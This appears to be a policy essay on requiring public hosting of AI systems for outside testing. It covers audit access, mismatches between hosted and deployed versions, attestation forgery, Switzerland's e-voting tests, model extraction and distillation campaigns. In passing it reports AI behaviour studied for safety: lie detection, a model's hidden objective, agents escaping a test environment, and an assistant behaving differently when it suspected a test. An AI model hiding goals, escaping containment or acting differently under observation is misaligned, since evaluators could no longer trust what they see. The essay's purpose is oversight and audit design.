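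Cen and Alur take a middle position. They regard query access as the minimum an audit needs, because it tests the trained model itself. Two models trained on the same data with the same procedure can differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who sees only the data or the procedure cannot know how the final model behaves. They compare querying a model to crash-testing a car. But they accept that querying reveals nothing about a developer's intentions, and that some audits need more than query access.

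Recent experiments suggest that how much testers can learn from a hosted version depends on the flaw. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas seeing the model's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Someone testing for such a gap therefore loses little by seeing only outputs, provided they can send enough queries.

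Another task was to detect lies by four language models. The score was the chance that an auditing network would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork. The networks scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 replies without access to the models' inner layers, and 0.92 after training on only 100 replies with access to one layer. Even with access to every layer, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that had not come up in training. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not.

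The remaining task is the most awkward for public hosting. The auditing networks had to detect when a developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Given only yes-or-no outputs, they did no better than chance, however many queries they made. The models in this experiment were tiny, with five input numbers each, but the difficulty is general because a plausible false answer looks the same as a true one.

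### Whether the hosted version matches the deployed system

Cen and Alur write that the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to be faithful to how it behaves in practice. That holds only if testers query the system that is in use. A hosted version may have different instructions, stricter filters, fewer tools, older data or compressed weights. Suppose the agency's hosted copy flags claims that score above 70, but the deployed system flags those above 60, perhaps because somebody forgot to update a setting. Claims that score between 60 and 70 would then pass the public test but be flagged in practice.

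In April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote between pairs of answers. The version people could download was different from the one voters had judged. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters. That version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

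Meta had disclosed the difference, but in a phrase that was easy to miss. An operator required to host its system would be similarly tempted to host its best-behaved variant. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 27 private Meta models on LMArena's main ranking. If a developer tested 27 equally good variants and published only the best score, that score would exceed their true score by about two standard errors on average, through luck alone.

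Testing the wrong version can also make a system look worse than it is. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 access points that three unofficial resellers sold under the names of well-known models, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Some resellers' models gave less harmful answers than the official models, and others scored nearly twice as high as the official models for harmfulness.

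### Detecting a mismatch

Anyone who can query both versions can compare their answers statistically. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells people with a certain symptom to see a doctor 70% of the time in the hosted version and 60% of the time in the deployed one. If *p* and *q* are the two rates, the number of queries a tester must send to each version is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)².

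The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference where none exists (the significance level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). The terms in square brackets measure how much the two results vary by chance. Here the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 350 queries to each version.

Smaller differences take far more queries to detect. If the deployed system behaved like the hosted version nine times out of ten and showed the 60% behaviour only the tenth time, its overall rate would be 69%, and the tester would need about 33,000 queries to each version. If she compares a hundred questions at a 5% significance level, she should also expect about five false alarms even if the versions are identical.

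A simple fraud model that always gives the same answer to the same claim is easier to check, since one mismatched answer proves that two versions differ in some way. Language models can't be checked this way. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set models to choose the most likely next word every time, which should remove the randomness. Even so, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies on 100 prompts.

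Customers of AI services have a similar problem, because a provider can save money by quietly substituting a cheaper model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta released. But Cai and colleagues found that the same kind of test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model. They also warn that a dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

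Newer tests are more sensitive. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer is according to the claimed model's probabilities, corrects for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that remain surprising. In 13 of 16 test cases, 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, gave it at least a 69% chance of detecting a substitute model that produced 10% of the answers. In one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it never detected the swap, even with 400 requests.

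These tests try to ignore differences that a customer would consider innocent. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) points out that new instructions can substantially change the same model's answers, and *AgentProv* (2026) warns that text-based tests can wrongly flag an honest provider. A public tester should not ignore such differences, because an instruction can add or remove a flaw as easily as a change of model can.

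A greater obstacle is that the tests require either the claimed model's weights or access to a trusted copy, and the public would usually have neither for a city's fraud model. Claimants could instead enter their own details into the hosted version and compare the result with the decision they received, and a welfare charity could pool a few hundred such comparisons. This would be impossible where the people affected are never told the system's decision.

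### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a computer chip certify which model it is running. The model runs in a protected region of the processor that the machine's other software cannot read or alter. As the model loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one weight changes. It signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. A user can check the signature and compare the hash with a published one. If the hosted and deployed systems both attest to the same hash, they are running the same model.

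In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues extended this to link a model's test results to each answer it later gives. They suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a record in court to prove which model was driving. Similarly, a letter refusing a benefit could carry a code proving that the publicly tested model had made the decision. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to AI that helps assess grant applications.

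How much protection slows a system depends on the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, which used ordinary processors, produced about two tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of less than 3% in total output when a recent Nvidia graphics chip with built-in protection served 64 requests at once.

Security is a more serious limit. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al., 2026) showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge attestations using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and could even pass Nvidia's check while running the work outside the protected region. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks, but the operator whose honesty is in doubt may well own the machine and so have that access. Attestation is more convincing if the system runs in the data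 centre of a cloud company that the operator does not control.

Even a genuine attestation covers only what the operator loads into the protected region. If the cut-off score or the claims database is outside it, the operator can change either without changing the hash. A city agency might do better to sign a statement listing every known difference between its two versions, with a penalty for leaving one out, and let an inspector compare the versions occasionally.

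### Choosing what to host

If the operator updates the hosted version whenever the deployed system changes, the two stay the same, but testers may be unable to reproduce a flaw that someone else found last week. Cattell and colleagues note that users often cannot see which version they are using, and that a flaw can no longer be reproduced once it is repaired. A frozen copy solves this, but testers gradually end up testing a system that nobody uses any more. It would be better to update both together, number each version and keep the old ones available for a few months. This would not help with systems that adapt to each user. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a flaw may then exist in only one person's version.

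Testing with real records would be more realistic but would reveal private information about the people in them. Invented records avoid this problem, but they tend to contain only the flaws their makers thought of. If all the invented X-rays are sharp and correctly labelled, nobody will discover that the hospital's model fails on blurred images from an old scanner. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that outside users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. Letting testers supply their own data would add some of the variety that invented records lack. For example, a patient may be willing to upload her own scan.

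The choice between a full agent and a bare model matters most for systems that act. Testers can see whether a bare model would write a dangerous command, but not whether the surrounding software would carry it out. A hosted agent needs tools, and real ones are risky. Goyal and colleagues mention the OpenAI agents that escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Imitation tools, such as a mailbox that sends nothing, are safer. But the agent may behave differently if it can tell they are fake, as Irarrázaval's email assistant did when it grew more cautious after suspecting a security exercise.

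Confidence scores let testers learn more from each query. Suppose a cash payment raises a claim's fraud score from 40 to 55, and the cut-off is 60. A tester who sees only "flagged" or "not flagged" will miss this effect unless it pushes a claim past the cut-off. For language models, the probabilities of individual words serve a similar purpose, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that they allow more accurate estimates than sampling answers does. Since exact scores also help people copy the model, an operator might show them only to registered testers.

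Explanations are less valuable because they may not reflect how the system reached its decision, but testers can check them. If the hosted version gives irregular wages as the reason for a flag, a claimant can resubmit the same claim with regular wages and see whether the flag disappears.

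## Switzerland's compulsory public tests of electronic voting

Swiss law on electronic voting goes further than New York's bill would have. A canton, one of the country's 26 states, may offer online voting only if the public can read the system's code, attack a copy of it and earn money for useful reports. The federal government also appoints its own examiners. The software is not AI, but it allows a rare comparison because testers of a hosted version, readers of published code and examiners working in private have all worked on the same system, with very different results in 2019.

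### The test of 2019

By 2019 four cantons were using a system run by Swiss Post, the national postal service, with software from Scytl. The system offered individual verifiability. Each voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer, and after voting online she checked that the website showed the code for her answer. If a virus on her computer had changed her vote, the website should have shown a different code. Swiss Post wanted to introduce a new version that also offered universal verifiability, meaning auditors could check a mathematical proof that the count included every vote unaltered.

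According to the Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the government decided in April 2017 to require providers of electronic voting systems to publish their source code. That year the Confederation and the cantons also agreed to require a public intrusion test, in which outsiders try to break in. They contributed 250,000 francs, and Swiss Post paid the rewards. Under the rules in the Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, testers could not attack the cantons or the printers or flood the servers with traffic, and they earned nothing for tricking people with fake messages.

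The test ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019 on a simulated vote. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) reports that around 3,200 participants from 137 countries submitted 173 findings. The authorities confirmed 16 of them, none critical, and nobody got into the ballot box. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* reports that 3,186 people registered, but only 822 asked for voting cards and 80 submitted anything. The top reward was 50,000 francs, for a way to manipulate votes without detection, but the 16 confirmed findings earned only about $2,000 in total.

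Swiss Post had published the source code on 7 February, and by the end of the test people who read the code had sent in 84 findings. Swiss Post accepted 28, of which three were critical. One of these also affected the older version, so Swiss Post withdrew its system from the vote of 19 May. The canton of Geneva, which ran the only other system, withdrew it that summer, and Switzerland had no online voting until 2023.

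### The three critical errors

Before the count, a series of servers mixes the encrypted votes so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. A dishonest server could replace some votes while mixing them, so each server has to prove that the votes it passes on are the ones it received. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that a server could fake this proof.

The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server fixes a number without revealing it, and should be unable to change it later. In simplified form, the envelope is

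*C* = *H*^*r* × *G*^*a*,

where *a* is the number inside, *r* is a random number that hides it, and *H* and *G* are public. (The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock.) Now suppose the server knows a number *e* for which *G* = *H*^*e*. Then *C* is simply *H*^(*r* + *ea*), and any other *r* and *a* that give the same exponent will open the same envelope. If *e* is 3, an envelope sealed with *r* = 5 and *a* = 1 has the exponent 8, but so does one with *r* = 2 and *a* = 2. The server can therefore seal a 1 and later "prove" that it sealed a 2.

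Working out *e* from *G* and *H* alone would take impossibly long. But Scytl's software produced both numbers by raising a fixed number to random exponents, and a server that kept those exponents could easily calculate *e*. A server following the rules would delete the exponents, but no auditor could check that it had. The remedy is to generate the public numbers by a published procedure that anyone can repeat and that gives nobody the exponents.

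After the mixing, the servers decrypt the votes and prove that they have done so correctly. For such a proof, the prover must answer a challenge that it could not foresee. Software normally computes the challenge from the prover's own data, but Scytl's software left out part of the statement to be proved, so a cheating prover could choose that part after seeing the challenge. Lewis, Pereira and Teague explained in *How not to prove your election outcome* that a dishonest decryption service could turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count.

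A similar omission undermined the codes that voters check at home. A malicious program on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote and still get back the codes she expected. This was the error in the older version, which the four cantons had used since 2016. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation because opening the ballot box would have revealed the invalid votes. In a longer paper with the same title, Haines, Lewis and colleagues add that a system used for a state election in New South Wales had one of the weaknesses, and that many other countries buy from the same vendor without publishing their code.

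Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) points out that an attacker would have needed control of its secure computers and help from several insiders to exploit the mixing error. This is a weak defence, since the proofs are meant to protect voters from dishonest insiders.

### Why certifiers and testers missed them

Federal law already required certification, and an accredited body had carried out its own intrusion test as part of that process. Swiss Post said that the mixing error had come to light in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. If so, the certifiers missed an incomplete fix. Scytl also had a formal mathematical proof that the system was secure. Lewis and her co-authors saw no reason to think the proof was wrong, but it assumed that the mixing was sound and did not cover how the software generated its public numbers.

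The participants in the intrusion test had little chance of finding the mixing and decryption errors. Both errors would have shown only if a server cheated, and the testers, however many took part, had no direct access to the servers that mixed and decrypted the votes. SCRT, the company that oversaw the test, acknowledged that this left very little scope to attack vote secrecy or corrupt votes inside the system.

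The error in the voters' codes, by contrast, could in principle have been exploited on the hosted version. Testers controlled their own computers, so one of them could have submitted a forged ballot and still received the right codes. Swiss Post had promised to pay anyone who defeated the codes unnoticed. But forging the ballot required knowing how the software computed its challenges, which is much easier to learn by reading the source code than by querying the system. SocietyByte, a magazine of the Bern University of Applied Sciences, argued that the serious flaws were visible even in the specification, which describes how the system's parts should work together.

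A few specialists found the mixing error, which thousands of testers missed. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern each discovered it independently of Lewis and her co-authors, so a cryptographer who studied that part of the system probably had a good chance of seeing it. Expertise and access to the documents mattered more than the number of testers.

Swiss Post's terms made it harder for outsiders to take part. Anyone who obtained the code officially had to promise not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication about it with the code's owners, so each new message could restart the 45 days. Lewis, Pereira and Teague never enrolled. They downloaded a copy that was circulating online and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was genuine. Haines and colleagues nevertheless credit the discoveries to the Swiss rule that required the code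 to be published. The government then hired several of its critics, including Haenni, Pereira and Teague, to examine the older version, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*.

A public trial in Washington, D.C., had gone very differently in 2010. The city planned to let overseas voters return their ballots online, and a few weeks before the election it published the code and invited anyone to attack a mock vote. Within 48 hours, a team led by J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, had taken over the server and changed every vote. Officials took nearly two business days to notice, although the team had made the website play the university's fight song to people who had just voted. The city dropped its plan for that election. Outsiders could have found the flaw that let the team in by reading the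 code, but they had to attack a running system to learn how slowly officials would react.

### The ordinance of 2022

The Swiss authorities concluded that certification had failed and that publishing the code had worked. *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights* (Federal Chancellery, 2022), the official commentary on the new rules, acknowledges that earlier evaluations had missed significant flaws that came to light after the code was published. The new ordinance (Federal Chancellery, 2022) took effect on 1 July 2022, and four of its articles make up the testing scheme.

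Article 10 deals with closed examination. The canton or the system's operator used to commission the certifiers, but the Chancellery now appoints independent examiners for the cryptography, the software, the infrastructure and the defences against intruders. The canton must give the examiners access to the system and the documents they need, and the authorities must publish the results, except for passages exempt under freedom of information or data protection law.

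Article 11 lists what the canton must publish. The Federal Chancellery requires the source code and its documentation, instructions that let experts run the system on their own computers, descriptions of known flaws, and evidence that the working programs were built from the published code. This evidence guards against a public version that differs from the deployed one. Widely used components from other suppliers, such as operating systems and databases, are exempt.

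Under article 12, anyone can download this material free of charge and without registering. It must be available in good time before the system is used, which means about six months before, according to the commentary. People may study, alter and run the code for non-commercial purposes, discuss it with others and publish what they find. The owner may ask them to report flaws promptly and delay publication. But the owner can't sue a researcher merely for publishing too early, because the Federal Chancellery's rules allow legal action over a breach of the owner's conditions only if someone has used the code commercially or put it into operation.

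Article 13 requires each canton to name a body that receives suggestions from the public, including people who have read the code and people who have attacked the online system in a public test. The Federal Chancellery requires this body to assess each suggestion, tell the sender its decision and publish the outcome. People whose suggestions improve security must receive a suitable reward, which according to the commentary should reflect the seriousness of the flaw and be large enough to attract experts. The body may be the operator itself, and in practice Swiss Post judges the reports together with YesWeHack, a bug bounty company. An operator has an interest in calling flaws minor, so it helps that outsiders can read its reasons and challenge them.

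The Chancellery put the cost of the first stage of reform at 1.2 to 1.5 million francs for the cantons and about 1.25 million for the Confederation, with the closed examinations among the main expenses. The rewards for reporting flaws have cost much less. *Ensuring greater security* (Dauner, 2026) puts Swiss Post's total payments since the bounty began at about 246,000 euros, excluding the cost of the staff who read the reports.

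### What the later tests found

Swiss Post has held a public intrusion test every year since 2022. The three most recent give a mixed picture:

| Year | Participation | Reports | Confirmed or rewarded | Most serious | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,186 people registered | 173 | 16 | Best practice | About $2,000 |
| 2024 | 6,923 internet addresses | 4 | 1 | Low | 4,500 francs |
| 2025 | 2,600 internet addresses | 26 | 1 | Best practice | 500 euros |
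| 2026 | 5,479 internet addresses | 85 | 6 | High | About 38,000 francs |

Counting internet addresses overstates the number of serious testers. Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024) found that only 146 of the 6,923 addresses made more than 50 attempts to reach the voting server. In 2025 Swiss Post classed 16 of the 26 reports as informative but rewarded only one. Its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* (2025) shows that the rewarded report led only to clearer documentation.

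The 2024 test used an exact copy of the real system, including its outer defences. The site answered 78% of requests with "forbidden", so those defences may have blocked much of the testing. In 2026 Swiss Post switched off some of the network protection for 20 selected testers so that they could examine what lay behind it. Dauner (2026), in *Hacker test passed*, reports one high-severity flaw, which could have disabled the voting server but not altered any votes. He does not say whether one of the 20 found it, and participation had also doubled, so the finding may not be a result of the change. The change still makes sense, because the outer defences of an exact copy can keep testers from finding flaws behind them. An operator may learn more by deliberately weakening those defences.

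The standing bounty, which rewards flaws found in the code and documents throughout the year, produced its best results early. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) covers 18 reports from the last four months of that year. Swiss Post accepted ten, rated two of them high severity and paid 27,600 euros. One of the two came from Haines, who noticed that the software often checked whether a message carried a valid signature but not whose signature it was. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 30 September 2025* (2025) covers 103 reports from the third quarter of 2025. Swiss Post rejected 84, was still reviewing 14 and accepted five, all of low severity. It paid 4,500 euros, or about 44 euros per report, compared with more than 1,500 in late 2021.

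This decline may mean that outsiders have already found most of the serious flaws, which would be a success. It may also mean that the best researchers have moved on, as they tend to do in other bounties, and less careful ones have arrived. The totals fit both explanations. Either way, Swiss Post now has to read about twenty reports for each one it accepts, a burden that operators elsewhere also face.

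By July 2026 nobody had reported a critical flaw through the bounty, but hired examiners were still finding less serious ones. The Chancellery hired Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland to attack the voting application with full access to its source code, its documentation and a test environment. The company's January 2026 report lists two vulnerabilities: a missing access control and a way to insert content into a page. The public could have read the same code, although these flaws may have been new in the version tested.

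None of these tests covered everything that can go wrong in an election. In March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt its electronic ballot box, and about 2,000 votes went uncounted. Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the canton blamed the USB sticks needed for decryption and said the fault had no connection with Swiss Post's system. Public testers had attacked Swiss Post's servers but had not tested how the canton handled its USB sticks. Swissinfo later reported that prosecutors had found indications of possible electoral fraud and opened a criminal investigation, and that the canton had suspended its e-voting trial until the end of the year.

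### What carries over to neural networks

A voting system must record each vote as the voter cast it and count it as recorded. Because this definition of correct behaviour is exact, Lewis and her co-authors could show that the system was flawed with a single example that anyone could check, a file in which the votes had changed and the proof still passed. Nobody can write a comparable definition of a fraudulent claim or a cancerous shadow on a scan, which is largely why neural networks are used to find them. So when a claimant reports that the city's model has wrongly flagged her, the agency can reply that every model makes some mistakes.

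The agency could make such reports easier to judge by publishing standards in advance. It might promise, for instance, that the model will wrongly flag people paid in cash at most slightly more often than others. To show that the model had broken this standard, a tester would need many cases and would have to know which of the flagged claims were honest. A few standards can be exact even for a neural network. If a hospital promises that its chatbot will never reveal another patient's record, a single example shows that the promise was broken.

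The Swiss results support publishing code more than hosting systems publicly. People found all three critical errors by reading material that showed how the system worked, and reading a neural network's weights reveals far less. The Swiss approach could apply with little change to the ordinary software around a model. Readers could check, for example, how the agency prepares the fraud model's data.

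However, the Swiss intrusion tests probably understate what public hosting would achieve for AI. The voting website worked correctly from the outside, and the worst errors were on servers that testers could not reach. A neural network's flaws often appear in its outputs, as they did when Twitter's users noticed which people the cropping tool cut out of photos.

The legal provisions are the easiest part to transfer to AI, because free access, limits on lawsuits and published verdicts do not depend on the kind of software. The Chancellery can also enforce its rules effectively, since a canton needs its authorisation for every online vote and can fall back on paper if refused. A city could forbid its welfare agency to use a model until the public has had six months to test it, while caseworkers continue to review claims by hand. This would give the city no power over a developer that does not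 intend to release its model.

Openness was also less risky for the Swiss voting system than it would be for many AI systems. The Chancellery argued that criminals could probe the voting system illegally at any time, whereas a public test gave well-meaning people the same opportunity. That argument is reasonable for a system that is about to go online anyway, but not for a general model that outsiders cannot yet reach. A well-designed voting system also remains secure even if attackers know everything about it except the secret keys, while a fraud-detection model may stop working once people learn which answers get past it.

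## Reverse engineering, copying and practice for attackers

Anyone can query a publicly hosted version, including people who want to steal the model or evade it. Its answers can help them work out the weights, train a copy, or rehearse an attack before trying it on the deployed system. Public hosting is worthwhile only if it helps honest testers more than attackers, which depends largely on what attackers could already do without it.

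### Working out the weights

Suppose the city's fraud model is very simple. It multiplies each of *d* facts about a claim by a weight and adds the products to a starting number *b*, so the score is

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ..., with *d* products in all.

A tester who enters zero for every fact gets back *b*. If she changes only the first fact to one, the score becomes *b* + *w*₁, and subtracting *b* gives the first weight. Doing this for all *d* facts takes *d* + 1 queries in total. With 20 facts, 21 queries reveal the whole model, and a limit of ten a day would delay her only until the third day. If the form does not accept zeros, she can enter 21 sufficiently different claims and solve the resulting equations.

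Many real models turn the score into a probability with a standard curve, but anyone can reverse the curve and proceed as before. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models on commercial services that let customers train models and offer them to others. On Amazon's service, they recovered a model that recognised handwritten digits with 650 queries in about 70 seconds. On another, BigML, they needed 1,150 queries to recover a credit-rating model that worked through a series of yes-or-no questions.

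Neural networks take more work to copy, because the formula changes as units switch on and off. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes an attack that recovered a network of 100,000 weights almost exactly with about three million queries. But the attack needed very precise scores, and a large language model may have a million times as many weights.

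Outsiders have recovered part of a language model from its outputs. In its last step, a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for each of the thousands of tokens it could produce next. If there are 2,048 internal numbers, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 basic lists. Someone who collects enough lists of scores will find that each new one is a mixture of those already collected. The number of lists needed to reach this point reveals the width of the final layer, and the lists themselves reveal its weights, apart from a change of coordinates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models this way for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the final layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main products, would cost under $2,000.

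The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google restricted the features that had exposed the scores. The restrictions were reasonable, but honest researchers had used those features too. The attack did limited damage because it recovered only one layer out of dozens, which is not a working model. Recovering the weights is therefore a serious danger for a small scoring model but, so far, a minor one for a large language model.

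### Training a copy on the answers

Someone can copy a large model's abilities without its weights by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. Developers call this distillation and often use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Doing it to a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service.

The fullest public account of such copying is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's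 campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a smaller campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning, apparently so that someone could reproduce it in languages other than English. Google says that it noticed the campaign in real time, and that companies and researchers around the world have made similar attempts.

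In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to copy American models, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026). In September, OpenAI reported another campaign, which had begun by early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the people behind it obtained reasoning that OpenAI hides from users by manipulating their conversations with the models, not by breaking into anything.

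The American government has so far responded mainly with warnings. In April, a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused China and others of copying on an industrial scale, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In September, the federal security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory that names six firms and calls copying the core of their strategy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it, in response to the allegations. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

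China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. The accusers have a commercial interest, and the agencies got at least one detail wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release it until August 2025. Still, three competing companies describe much the same behaviour, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers. Copying on this scale probably took place, though it is harder to judge how much it contributed to the copiers' models.

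Danger to the public should count for more than a developer's lost revenue in deciding whether to require public hosting. Anthropic argues that copying creates such a danger because the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since the copier chooses which answers to train on and need not include refusals. However, all of this copying happened through access the companies sold voluntarily.

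### Practising on the hosted version

A person who wants to get a false claim past the fraud model will probably fail several times first. On the deployed system, each failure takes weeks and may lead to prosecution. If one false claim in five gets through, he can expect four failures there before a success. With a hosted version, he can test claims in private, without the delay or the risk of prosecution, and submit only the one that worked. If he has trained a copy of the model, he can practise on that instead, and the operator won't see any of his attempts.

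The same applies to inputs that fool an image classifier and to jailbreaks. Attacks on one model often work on others, so attackers may even be able to use a publicly hosted model to practice for an attack on a system that has never been hosted publicly.

People who learn how a welfare formula works can cheat it, as happened in Colombia. Interviewers there recorded facts about poor households, and a formula turned those facts into a score that decided who qualified for benefits. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a suspicious number of households began to score just inside the cut-off for benefits at about the time local officials received the formula. Officials probably did more of the cheating than households did, and they had the formula itself rather than a system to query. But when 21 queries are enough to work out a formula, letting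 people query it is almost the same as publishing it.

American tax law addresses this danger by allowing the Internal Revenue Service to keep secret its standards for choosing which returns to audit, if disclosing them would seriously impair tax collection.

Some changes in behaviour do the agency no harm. If late paperwork raises a claimant's fraud score and she learns to file on time, both sides are better off. People also can't easily game facts that the agency checks for itself. Someone who discovers that the model gives high earners higher fraud scores gains nothing by understating his wages if the city already has them from his employer.

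A single discovery can help both honest claimants and cheats. Suppose testers find that being paid in cash raises the fraud score. Honest claimants then have evidence of unfair treatment, and cheats know to say they are paid by bank transfer. That knowledge becomes useless to cheats if the agency decides the factor is unfair and removes it, but they can go on exploiting it if the factor does predict fraud and the agency keeps it. Public hosting therefore does the most harm to the agency's best signals of fraud, unless the agency can verify them.

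### When secrecy works

People in computer security have long debated whether publishing flaws helps attackers or defenders more. Law professor Swire argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that there is no general answer, because disclosure can help each side a little or a lot. He named each of the four combinations after a community that behaves as if that combination applies to it.

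| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: publish | Information sharing: tell selected people |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: publishing has little effect on security | Military: keep secret |

Swire's explanation of why secrecy fails is more useful here than the table. A pit covered with leaves will catch the first attacker, but later ones will walk round it. Hidden defences work less well when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they learn.

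By these standards, secrecy does little to protect a popular chatbot, because its users send millions of queries, see the answers at once and compare notes on public forums. Secrecy protects the fraud model better, since a claimant may apply only once or twice a year and learn nothing except the decision. An organised gang that submits hundreds of false claims would learn faster, so the agency should worry more about gangs than about individuals.

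Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying the habits of computer security to AI research. A software company can usually write a patch and send it to every user within days. But many harmful uses of AI exploit weaknesses in people and institutions, and no patch can make the public recognise a faked voice. They also asked whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders could use it better than attackers. They were writing about publishing research, but both questions apply equally to a publicly hosted AI system.

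Others reply that restricting access protects little and hurts defenders. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, criticised Anthropic for offering its Mythos model at first only to selected organisations. It argues that attackers can only exploit a software bug, while defenders can remove it permanently, and that a bank with the same AI as its attackers has an advantage because it can scan its own code. It adds that attackers already have comparable tools. Aisle, a security start-up, tested eight models, described as cheap and openly available, on code in which Mythos had found a well-known flaw. All eight detected it.

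The comparison is less damaging to Anthropic's policy than it looks, because Aisle pointed the models at the relevant code, and finding that code is a large part of the work. R Street also cites a test of reproducing real software vulnerabilities on which an older public Claude model scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%. Mythos therefore failed about half as often, so public models had not made the restriction pointless.

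A larger problem with using this argument to support a hosting duty is that disclosing a model's flaw may not lead to a permanent repair. A bank can remove a bug from its code for good, but a developer that trains a model to resist one jailbreak may leave a reworded version working. Secrecy also gives weak protection against such a flaw. It makes sense to ask of each flaw whether the operator can fix it and whether attackers could find it without the hosted version. If the hospital's model misreads images from an old scanner, the vendor can retrain it on such images, and few people would want to exploit the error in the meantime. If the city's fraud model relies on claimants' own reports of their working hours, the flaw will last until the city finds another source for that information.

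### What a duty to host would add

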